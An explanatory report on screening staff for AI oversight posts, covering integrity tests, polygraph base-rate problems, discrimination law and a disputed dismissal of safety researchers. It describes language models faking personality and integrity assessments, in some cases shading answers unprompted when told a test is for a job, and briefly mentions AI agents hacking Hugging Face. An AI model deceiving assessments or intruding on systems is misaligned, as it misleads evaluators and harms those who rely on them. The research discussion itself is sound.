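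Their second study, also from 2024, is more relevant to a developer because it included an integrity test. According to Deeper Signals, a company that sells assessments, 655 business students and several language models answered integrity and conscientiousness measures, both as ordinary ratings and as forced choices. Hogrefe reports that the models were weaker on integrity than on other traits, and that forced choice was harder to fake for both people and models.

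The models did not always outperform people. Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 attempts by ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently beat the humans. When the researchers coached it on the methods for detecting fakers, it claimed to recognise fewer invented items, which removed any meaningful difference between it and the human fakers. Coaching barely changed its results on the lie scale.

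Situational judgement tests offer less protection than their reputation suggests. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave five chatbots a teamwork test with 12 dilemmas. For each dilemma, test-takers chose the best and worst of four responses, and total scores could range from −24 to 24. The scoring key was based on ratings from 109 experts and was not public, so the chatbots could not have memorised it. The comparison group was 276 applicants for pilot training who took the test as part of a real selection process.

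| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| you.com assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Google Gemini | 13.9 |

If the applicants' scores follow a bell curve, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than about 94% of them. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* reports that six widely used models, including DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-o1, also all beat the human average across five tests. An SJT about honest reporting would probably be no harder for a chatbot than one about teamwork, since the approved answers appear throughout the codes of conduct and safety policies in models' training data.

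A candidate who pastes the test questions and the job advertisement into a chatbot might get flattering answers without asking for them. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In one condition, they told the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In another, they said the test was part of the selection process for a job at a psychological treatment centre, but didn't tell the models to look good. Most models scored lower in the second condition, especially on Machiavellianism and narcissism.

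Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and weaknesses in one generation are a poor guide to the next. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf found in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (2024) that GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile on a verbal test but did extremely badly at completing number series. Later models are far better at mathematics. A developer should assume that the early weakness on integrity items has gone too, unless tests on current models show otherwise. Models can now also act as agents that open a web page and fill in a test on their own, so a candidate no longer needs to copy and paste questions, which monitoring software might notice. If the employer also uses AI to score the answers, a person may never read what the candidate's chatbot wrote.

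The best evidence against alarm comes from real applicants. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared large sets of scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Average scores hardly changed, and the small changes went in both directions. Either few applicants were using chatbots or the chatbots were not helping them much. A chatbot may add little on the personality test because people can already fake well without one.

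An average across thousands of applicants can hide a few dozen cheats, though, and a few would be enough to worry a developer. Applicants to AI companies are also unusually practised at using chatbots. The case for supervising the test is strong even if most candidates would never cheat, because the developer cannot tell who wrote the answers to an unsupervised written test.

### Measures of malevolence that nobody can fake

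One way to deal with faked questionnaires is to measure something that candidates cannot control. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that rulers with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had been involved in some of history's worst catastrophes. They called such traits malevolent and proposed developing manipulation-proof measures of them to screen people such as heads of government and chief executives. Supporters have since suggested also screening politicians, civil servants and the staff of AI developers, and testing people again before promotion.

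Many of the suggested measures record the body's reaction to something unpleasant. Most people's pupils widen when they see a distressing picture, and one study used weak pupil responses in children aged four to seven to predict later conduct problems. Another method tracks the muscle around the eye to measure how strongly a person startles while looking at disturbing images. Others record electrical activity in the brain or scan its blood flow. Supporters want to combine several measures whose errors are unrelated, so that one could catch what another misses. Some would add covert behavioural tests like those that police forces run on their own officers. Nobody yet has a battery of this kind that is ready for hiring. (The polygraph, which also records bodily reactions, has a poor reputation for accuracy.)

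A psychologist who wrote his doctorate on reducing this kind of distortion replied that he had started out optimistic but become much more pessimistic. His main objection is that measures that are hard to fake tend to contain much more random error, so questionnaires often predict an individual's behaviour better despite their bias. He also disagrees that the field is neglected, since psychologists have spent decades trying to reduce faking.

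A test that nobody can fake may still predict misconduct less well than one that people can fake, if it measures the trait poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that callousness correlates 0.40 with later misconduct and is the only link between the tests and misconduct. A questionnaire that correlates 0.70 with callousness when people answer honestly would then correlate 0.28 (0.70 × 0.40) with misconduct. If faking removed a third of that, 0.19 would remain. An unfakeable pupil test that correlates only 0.30 with callousness would correlate 0.12 with misconduct. It would need a correlation of nearly 0.50 with callousness to match the faked questionnaire.

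Supporters answer that because oversight posts are few and the stakes are high, a developer could justify a test that would be far too expensive for hiring cashiers. That is a fair reason to fund research, but not to use the tests now, because paying more for a noisy measure does not make it accurate. Even a perfect measure of malevolence would miss a kind evaluator who leaves out a bad test run to avoid letting her team down.

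Other people's opinions are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire, and Huber and colleagues note that ratings by people who know the candidate predict performance substantially better than self-ratings do. Candidates can still charm some of these people or, if they are powerful, frighten them. The developer would do better to choose whom it asks than to rely on references the candidate supplies. It could start with people who worked under the candidate in an earlier job and no longer depend on the candidate for a promotion.

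## Why rare betrayal is hard to screen for

Betrayal is so rare that, even if every candidate answered honestly, a valid test would miss most of the people who would betray an oversight post. Nearly everyone it rejected would be trustworthy.

### A thousand candidates

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 candidates, 10 of whom would betray the post if they got it, for example by selling model weights or sabotaging a monitoring system. The developer gives everyone an integrity test and rejects the 100 with the worst scores. This example assumes that the tendency to betray follows a bell curve, that the 10 betrayers have it most strongly, and that the test's validity is its correlation with this tendency. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' estimates provide two validity values to try, 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour in general and 0.15 for such behaviour in employers' records.

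With a validity of 0.32, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The strongest 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and the people in it average 2.67.
2. Their test scores therefore average 0.32 × 2.67 = 0.85 standard deviations towards the bad end, with a spread of about 0.95 around that point.
3. The worst 100 scores start 1.28 standard deviations towards the bad end. The average betrayer falls short of this by 0.43, which is 0.45 of the betrayers' own spread.
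4. About 33% of a bell curve lies more than 0.45 standard deviations above its middle, so the screen catches 3.3 of the 10.

| | Validity 0.32 | Validity 0.15 | Drawing lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayers rejected | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Honest people rejected | 96.7 | 98.1 | 99 |
| Betrayers who pass | 6.7 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 90.1% | 90% |
| Chance that a rejected person would betray | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1% |

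Sensitivity is the share of betrayers that the screen rejects, and specificity is the share of honest people that it passes. Neither gives the chance that a particular rejected person would have betrayed the post. That also depends on the base rate, the share of betrayers among all candidates:

chance = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The better test correctly rejects 0.33 × 0.01, or 0.0033, of all candidates. It also rejects 0.098 × 0.99, or 0.097, who are honest. Dishonest people are therefore 0.0033 / (0.0033 + 0.097), or about 0.033, of those who fail, so even with the better test, about 29 of every 30 candidates who fail are honest.

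Moving the pass mark doesn't help much. If the developer rejected only the 10 candidates with the worst scores, it would catch fewer than one betrayer on average, and about 94% of those rejected would be honest. To catch 8 of the 10 betrayers, it would have to reject about 480 candidates using the better test, or about 670 using the weaker one.

These figures probably overstate how well the tests predict betrayal. They are based on the assumptions that a correlation found for lateness, absence and petty theft also holds for betrayal, and that the tendency to betray already exists when the candidate applies, although most known insiders turned later.

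Nobody knows the true base rate, and it differs by kind of failure. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates would soften a finding to please a manager, and the test predicted that with a validity of 0.32, about 38 of the 100 rejected candidates would be among them. The arithmetic makes common faults much easier to screen for, but there is little reason to think that integrity tests predict who would soften a finding.

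### Integrity tests on real employees

The same pattern appears in real data. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined five studies, all run by test publishers, in which employers hired people regardless of their test scores and then recorded who was caught stealing or doing something similarly dishonest.

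In the largest of the five studies, 2,220 of 3,790 employees failed the test. The employer later dismissed 91 people for dishonesty, 75 of whom had failed. The test's sensitivity was therefore 82%, but it failed 59% of all employees, and choosing the same number at random would have caught about 53 of the 91. Of those who failed, 97% were never caught doing anything dishonest. Across the five studies, this share ranged from 73% to 97%.

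Some of the people nobody caught were surely thieves, so the true error rate is unknown. OTA concluded that the research was too weak to support or dismiss the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) objected in *Integrity Testing* that the report could mislead businesses and legislatures. Jones and Harris both worked for companies in the integrity-testing business.

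OTA also raised a problem that gets worse as tests get more consistent. An interviewer who unfairly dislikes someone keeps them out of one job, but the next interviewer may like them. A consistent test will give an honest person with an unlucky pattern of answers roughly the same bad score every time. If all frontier developers used the same questionnaire, it could shut that person out of the whole field.

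### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known treatment of this problem is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the evidence on the polygraph, or lie detector. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy used it to screen staff at its laboratories.

The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, usually a mock crime such as taking an object from a room. Only four also asked the general questions used in screening, such as whether the person had ever revealed secrets. The committee judged that polygraphs could tell lies from truth about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection", and that they would almost certainly do worse in screening. Laboratory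 volunteers lose very little if they fail, and a question about one stolen object is clearer than a question about a whole career. One employee may wonder whether a remark to her husband counts as revealing secrets, while another with the same history answers "no" without reacting.

To illustrate screening, the committee imagined giving 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The committee thought polygraphs could not reach 0.90 in practice, and the tests in the previous example would score much lower. An integrity test with a validity of 0.32 would score about 0.73, and one with a validity of 0.15 about 0.61.

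| Setting | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The committee modeled liars and truthful people as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Recalculating from that model gives the committee's figures, apart from small differences due to rounding. About 1,660 innocent people fail when the test catches exactly 80% of spies, and 40 fail when it catches 20%. At the 80% setting, someone who fails has a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy.

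A test that works well for detectives can be nearly useless for screening when very few of the people screened are guilty. The National Research Council gives the example of a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of the liars. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. Among employees, 1 in 1,000 of them guilty, only 0.4% of those who fail are guilty. The psychologist Kevin Murphy argued in *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987) that the dispute over the polygraph's accuracy was irrelevant to screening for rare offences, because even its strongest supporters did not claim the accuracy that such screening would need. If 1 person in 1,000 is guilty, even a test that catches every guilty person must fail fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest people for most of those who fail to be guilty.

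Doctors often start with an inaccurate test and follow it with a better one, such as a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. The committee found no second test of this kind for spies. A detailed investigation can identify them, but investigators would have to look into about 1,600 people to find 8 spies. Those people are under suspicion in the meantime. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which kept some officers from normal work for years and badly damaged morale.

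Agencies seemed to have dealt with this by choosing a lenient setting. The US Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 examinations, about 3%, produced a significant response or substantive information. Such a policy flags few innocent people but lets most spies pass. The committee thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, would probably have escaped detection for years even if he had taken three such tests. With training, a spy can also control some of the responses the machine records.

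The committee accepted that polygraphs might still deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, but this depends on people believing that the machine works. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when connected to a real polygraph than to an inactive one they think is working.

Later reviewers disagree about accuracy. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar examined 15 further years of research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) and concluded that its quality had barely improved and that the 2003 findings still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, pooled 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between whether people were lying and what the test indicated. They concluded that the test can be accurate and that laboratory results carry over to other settings.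 (Handler works for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.)

This disagreement matters less for screening than it seems to. Honts and colleagues themselves accept that very few people who apply for national security jobs are foreign agents. If a polygraph were 90% accurate with both liars and truthful people, then among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, it would catch 9 spies and flag 999 innocent employees. If betrayal were as rare among the people an AI developer screened, a lie detector this accurate would still be wrong about 99% of the people it flagged.

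### When rejecting honest people costs little

A developer might reply that it is filling jobs, not deciding anyone's guilt. With 1,000 applicants for 50 posts, it has to reject 950 people anyway, so it may as well reject those who pose slightly more risk.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether a high rate of false positives is a good reason to reject a valid test in hiring. *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"* (Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel, 1993) answered an earlier version of Martin and Terris's argument, saying that it depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) Predicting Infrequent Behavior* (Martin and Terris, 1994) maintained that it is generally a bad reason. Terris had represented the test publishers' association when OTA was preparing its report.

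Rejecting a candidate who scores badly often seems to favour the developer, even though he is almost certainly honest. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 candidates and one betrayal would cost it $1 billion. If a candidate among the 100 worst scorers has a 3.3% chance of betraying the post, the expected loss from hiring him is $33 million. For one of the other 900, the chance is 0.75% and the expected loss is $7.5 million. Rejecting the low scorer makes sense unless he is worth about $25 million more to the developer than his replacement.

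Employers have been able to estimate such gains since 1939, when H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of the share of hires expected to be satisfactory. O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables* reproduces part of them. That share depends on the test's validity, the share of people who would be satisfactory without the test, and the selection ratio, the share of candidates the employer hires. The same test helps more when the employer hires a smaller share of candidates. If 5% of people would be satisfactory and the test's validity is 0.15, hiring the top-scoring 5% raises the success rate from 5% to 9%, while hiring the top 20% raises it only to 7%.

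Here is the same reasoning applied to the developer with 50 posts, where "satisfactory" means that the person would not betray the post.

| How the developer fills 50 posts | Expected betrayers at validity 0.32 | Expected betrayers at validity 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws lots among all 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rejects the worst 100, then draws lots | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Hires the 50 best scorers | 0.04 | 0.19 |

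Hiring the best scorers looks far better than rejecting the worst. With the stronger test, hiring the best scorers cuts the expected number of betrayers by more than 90%, because someone with a strong tendency to betray will rarely score in the top 50 by luck.

But faking does the most damage at the top of a ranking, as it did with the ten candidates for two posts. If a foreign intelligence service coached two of the ten betrayers into the top 50, 4% of the developer's overseers would be betrayers, compared with 1% if the developer had chosen them at random. The 50 best scorers may also be bad at finding flaws in a model.

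The reply fails when candidates are scarce. If a developer needs four people who can judge whether a new model might help someone build a biological weapon, and the country has only four, it can't reject any of them without leaving a post empty. Rejecting the worst scorer, who is very probably honest, would leave three people to do the work of four. OTA quotes a warning from Sackett and colleagues that an employer must be able to turn away a large proportion of applicants to use an integrity test at all. In the studies OTA cites, between 30% and 60% of people failed.

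The National Research Council similarly argued that wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist is a greater loss than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener. It also thought that wrongly rejecting an applicant is a smaller loss than wrongly removing an employee who has been trained and knows the work. A developer that tests its existing evaluators should therefore require much stronger evidence to remove one than to turn down an applicant.

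### The expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If the developer fills its 50 posts by lot, it can expect 0.5 betrayers and, at $1 billion each, a loss of $500 million. Rejecting the worst 100 scorers first lowers this to $374 million with the better test and $452 million with the weaker one. Even the weaker test therefore saves an expected $48 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing. The larger the possible loss, the stronger the case for using even a poor test, provided enough good candidates remain.

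The average number of betrayers hired can also obscure the developer's risk of hiring at least one. The better test lowers that risk from about 40% to 32%, and the weaker one lowers it to 37%. Even 32% is too high if one betrayal could kill thousands of people.

Suppose the developer also limits what any one person can do, for instance by requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights, and these limits stop 90% of betrayals. That figure is invented, but the comparison does not depend on the exact number.

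| | Expected loss without limits | Expected loss with limits |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | $500 million | $50 million |
| Screen with validity 0.15 | $452 million | $45 million |
| Screen with validity 0.32 | $374 million | $37 million |

Limits that stopped just three betrayals in ten would save more than the better test does. They also work against people who became disloyal after they were hired and people who deceived the screeners. They slow honest people down, but they falsely accuse nobody because they don't require anyone to guess who is dishonest. The two measures work together, but a developer that could afford only one should choose the limits.

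The National Research Council was particularly concerned that officials who trusted the polygraph would relax other precautions. A little relaxation would cancel the benefit of an integrity test. The better test in the example lowers the risk from each hire by about a quarter. If managers then became less careful with people who had passed, and betrayals became a third more likely to succeed, the risk would return to its original level. With the weaker test, an increase of about a tenth would have the same effect.

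## Discrimination, legal limits and the loss of honest dissenters

Nearly all the candidates an integrity test rejects for an oversight post are honest, so it matters who they are. If a test rejects far more Black candidates than White ones, a US employer may have to justify it in court. Other laws restrict particular methods regardless of who fails them. Few laws stop an employer from rejecting candidates because they argue with their managers, though an oversight post may need such people.

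### The four-fifths rule

Adverse impact is a markedly lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's pass rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply to review alerts at a developer, and 60 of the men and 28 of the women pass a test. The pass rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's rate is only 70% of the men's. At least 32 women would have had to pass to reach four-fifths.

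An employer can defend a test with a ratio below 0.80 by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. A rejected candidate can still win by pointing to an equally good method with less adverse impact that the employer refused to use. The employer may not raise the ratio by adding points to one group's scores or lowering that group's pass mark, because Congress banned both in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, but candidates can still sue.

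The ratio means little when a developer fills only a few posts. If it hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. If it hired one more woman and one fewer man, the men's rate would be half the women's.

### Group differences on the two kinds of test

Scores on integrity tests differ little by sex or race. Ones and Viswesvaran (1998), in *Gender, Age, and Race Differences on Overt Integrity Tests*, compared the scores of more than 700,000 job applicants. Women scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than men, and White applicants scored only 0.04 higher than Black applicants. *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management, also reports few if any differences by sex or race.

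Younger people tend to score slightly worse, which OPM suggests may reflect youthful drug use and other misbehaviour. US federal law prohibits age discrimination only against workers aged 40 or over, so this gap favours the protected group. A developer could still lose some good young engineers who have outgrown the conduct that lowered their scores.

The gaps are wider on situational judgment tests (SJTs). Whetzel, McDaniel and Nguyen (2008), in *Subgroup Differences in Situational Judgment Test Performance*, found that White candidates scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than Black candidates, 0.29 higher than Asian candidates and 0.24 higher than Hispanic candidates. The racial gaps were larger on tests that depended more on mental ability.

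How much these gaps matter depends on the pass mark. The table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| White candidates who pass | Black candidates who pass the integrity test | Ratio | Black candidates who pass the SJT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 0.99 | 82% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 48% | 0.97 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.93 | 5% | 0.48 |

A developer would probably satisfy the four-fifths rule if it used either test only to reject the worst scorers. If it hired only the top tenth on a situational judgment test, it would break the rule and need good evidence that the test suits the job. A single developer can rarely run its own validation study, so its evidence would have to be that the dilemmas in the test closely match the work.

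In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues concluded that employers can generally leave out tests of general mental ability with little or no loss of validity, and that doing so substantially reduces adverse impact between Black and White candidates. They examined six selection methods, including integrity tests and situational judgment tests, using the revised validity estimates from Sackett's team. Psychologists had long believed that employers had to accept either less diversity or much worse predictions, because mental ability tests seemed to predict performance best and also produced large racial gaps. Selecting Black candidates at 80% of the rate for White candidates still requires giving up some validity, though less than psychologists had thought.

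Those results are about job performance, so they don't settle how best to predict misconduct. But they do suggest that a developer should keep a situational judgement test (SJT) of honesty from becoming a test of reading ability. Long, intricate dilemmas would favour people who read fast, and finding a flaw in a real experiment is a better test of a candidate evaluator's technical ability.

### Lie detectors and written honesty tests

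The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from requiring or even asking an applicant to take a lie-detector test. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice-stress analysers and similar machines that examiners use to judge honesty. The security officers who want to give candidates such tests would therefore be asking a US developer to break the law. The ban might also cover a pupil test for malevolence if the developer used it to judge honesty.

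Federal, state and local governments are exempt as employers, so an agency could polygraph the inspectors it sends to a developer. The federal government may also test some employees of defence and intelligence contractors. Makers of controlled drugs and some security firms have narrower exemptions for their own hiring.

An ordinary developer can use a polygraph only to investigate a specific loss, such as the theft of model weights. It may ask an employee who had access to the weights to take the test if it has reasonable grounds to suspect her, and it must explain those grounds in writing. She can refuse, and the developer may not dismiss her because of the result or her refusal without other evidence. This exemption at least limits polygraphs to questions about specific incidents, where they work better than in general screening.

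Written integrity tests fall outside the federal act, and most states allow them. QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests*, a summary of research for child welfare agencies, lists Massachusetts and Rhode Island as states with their own rules. Massachusetts includes written honesty examinations in its ban on lie detectors. Rhode Island permits them if they are not the main basis for a hiring decision. A developer could therefore use a written integrity test in San Francisco but not in Boston.

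### Psychological tests that count as medical examinations

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not give applicants a medical examination before offering them a job. A personality test may count as one, depending on what it can reveal. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), three brothers challenged a chain of rental shops that required employees to take a set of tests before being promoted. The tests included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company replied that it wanted to measure only traits relevant to work and that no psychologist had interpreted the answers.

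A federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the brothers. It held that the inventory was a medical examination, however the company meant to use the results, because it was partly designed to reveal mental illness and could hurt the prospects of someone with a mental illness. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states, none of them California. But the federal agency that enforces the act makes a similar distinction, treating tests of honesty, preferences and habits as non-medical.

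A developer can therefore give most integrity tests and SJTs to applicants before making an offer. Psychopathy predicts everyday misconduct at work, but the developer should be more careful with measures of it because some began as clinical tools. Questions about emotional stability can also come close to asking about depression or anxiety.

After making a conditional offer, a developer may require a medical examination if it does so for everyone entering that kind of job. If it then withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must show that the reason is related to the job and necessary for the business. For existing staff, the examination itself must meet that standard, so a developer has less freedom to examine engineers it is promoting into oversight posts than candidates it is hiring from outside.

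### Background reports in California

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, get the candidate's written permission and let her request a copy of the report.

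A candidate's right to a copy of the report is a problem for counterintelligence. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that companies cannot share such an assessment with the candidate, and that the act can therefore prevent checks for foreign influence. A spy who read the report would learn which of her contacts the investigators had found. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few clearly defined AI posts and leave them in place for everyone else.

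Any exception to a candidate's right to a copy of her report should be very narrow. When spies are rare, most candidates with a worrying report are honest, and some reports will include information about someone else with the same name. A candidate who can't see the report can't correct it. If the law removed her right to a copy, she would need another remedy, such as an independent reviewer with access to the file.

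California's rules also affect checks after hiring. *Open Questions*, part of the draft SL5 security standard, lists monitoring as an unresolved problem under California's privacy and background-report laws and under an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints. It also leaves open what screening of people who are not US citizens would be equivalent to the screening of citizens.

### European data protection

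The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a developer that screens candidates for a European office. It does not ban integrity tests, but the developer must have a legal ground for collecting the answers and may collect only what it needs. Consent is usually a weak ground, because a person who wants a job can hardly refuse.

The GDPR allows employers to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. This complicates the EU's Code of Practice, under which signatories promise background checks on people with access to unreleased model weights. A developer with offices in several EU countries may have to run a different check in each.

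Candidates also have a right to a copy of their data. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a candidate's answers in a professional examination, and the examiner's comments on them, were personal data. A candidate who fails an integrity test could probably obtain her answers and any notes about them, though not necessarily the scoring key. The GDPR also restricts letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, so a person with the power to change the outcome should review each rejection.

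### Passports, contacts and conduct

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it disputed how serious this was. It could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers.

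The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. By then, any foreign evaluator at Anthropic had gone more than two weeks without access to the models she might have had to test. The government could issue a similar order for another company's models, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls based on nationality.

A permanent ban on foreign staff would remove a large part of the profession. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of the people excluded would go to competitors in other countries. The remaining staff might be unsuited to the job, since an employer can't tell from someone's nationality whether they would soften a finding.

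Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality, as US arms-export rules already do in some cases. This approach would still exclude some people, because regulators have a policy of refusing arms-export licences for Chinese nationals. A developer might therefore have to keep them away from tests designed to draw out information about weapons. Just Security would limit the exclusion to that work and let them use the models for other purposes.

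US employment law also prohibits discrimination by national origin, and protects many permanent residents and refugees from discrimination based on citizenship. A developer can restrict someone's access when an export rule requires it, but a general policy of hiring only citizens would carry serious legal risk.

People on both sides can cite the case of the OpenAI engineer charged over the hidden recorder. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reported that he is a Saudi national who had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. A ban on Saudi citizens would have excluded him, along with every honest Saudi. A policy that followed ordinary export rules would not have restricted him, because he held a green card and those rules generally treat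 permanent residents like citizens.

A review of contacts would have revealed his part-time role at a venture capital fund focused on the Middle East. But he held it openly, and many honest engineers have similar ties. If the charges are true, his alleged visits to a room he had no permission to enter were a much better warning than his citizenship or his investments.

### Obedience and the willingness to report

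A test that favours people who follow rules and respect authority might reject the person who would refuse an order to delete a finding. The definition of misconduct adds to this worry, because QIC-WD's list of counterproductive actions includes revealing confidential information and arguing with colleagues as well as falsifying records. An evaluator who took a suppressed result to a regulator might argue with colleagues and reveal confidential information in order to expose falsified records.

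Some evidence suggests that agreeable, conscientious people are more obedient. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) followed up 66 people who had taken part in a fake French television game. The host had told them to give another contestant electric shocks, which they did not know were fake. When researchers measured their personalities eight months later, those who had given stronger shocks tended to be more conscientious and more agreeable, two traits that integrity tests reward. However, the sample was small, and shocking a stranger on a television set is very different from editing a report.

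In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write a message recruiting others for a plainly unethical study of sensory deprivation. About 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the study to an ethics committee. The three groups did not differ significantly on the main personality measures, which included honesty-humility. When the researchers described the situation to other students, about 4% expected to comply and 65% expected to report it.

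Real whistleblowers are also hard to identify by their traits. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples with nearly 19,000 people. Personal characteristics and circumstances were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had done so. The evidence does not show that integrity tests systematically reject whistleblowers, and it gives even less reason to think that the tests identify them.

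### The OpenAI dismissals

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the details.

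*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that had investigated the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs.

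Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told OpenAI's safety committees that they had stayed within the company's norms. They said the company was still writing its policies while Korbak worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

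In Wang's case, by contrast, the company had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she said its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it to the executive within minutes.

Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, and deleting the messages destroys the record that might show which it was. A company has good reason to ban them for confidential work, but it should put the rule in writing before enforcing it. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations in a memo.

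In a letter of October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Citing *The New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

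OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024) that the company had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outsiders and that the company had resented his warning to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising concerns.

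Disputed dismissals can distort a selection test that a developer checks against its own disciplinary records, because each dismissed researcher would count as an example of untrustworthy conduct. An independent panel should decide which cases count as misconduct before anyone uses them to validate a test.

### Scoring duty to the public

Test designers could answer the objection about obedience by rewarding duty to the public instead of loyalty to the employer. They could drop questions that penalise past trouble with authority, and write dilemmas in which the best response is to refuse a manager. Outside evaluators and members of the public would help set the scoring key.

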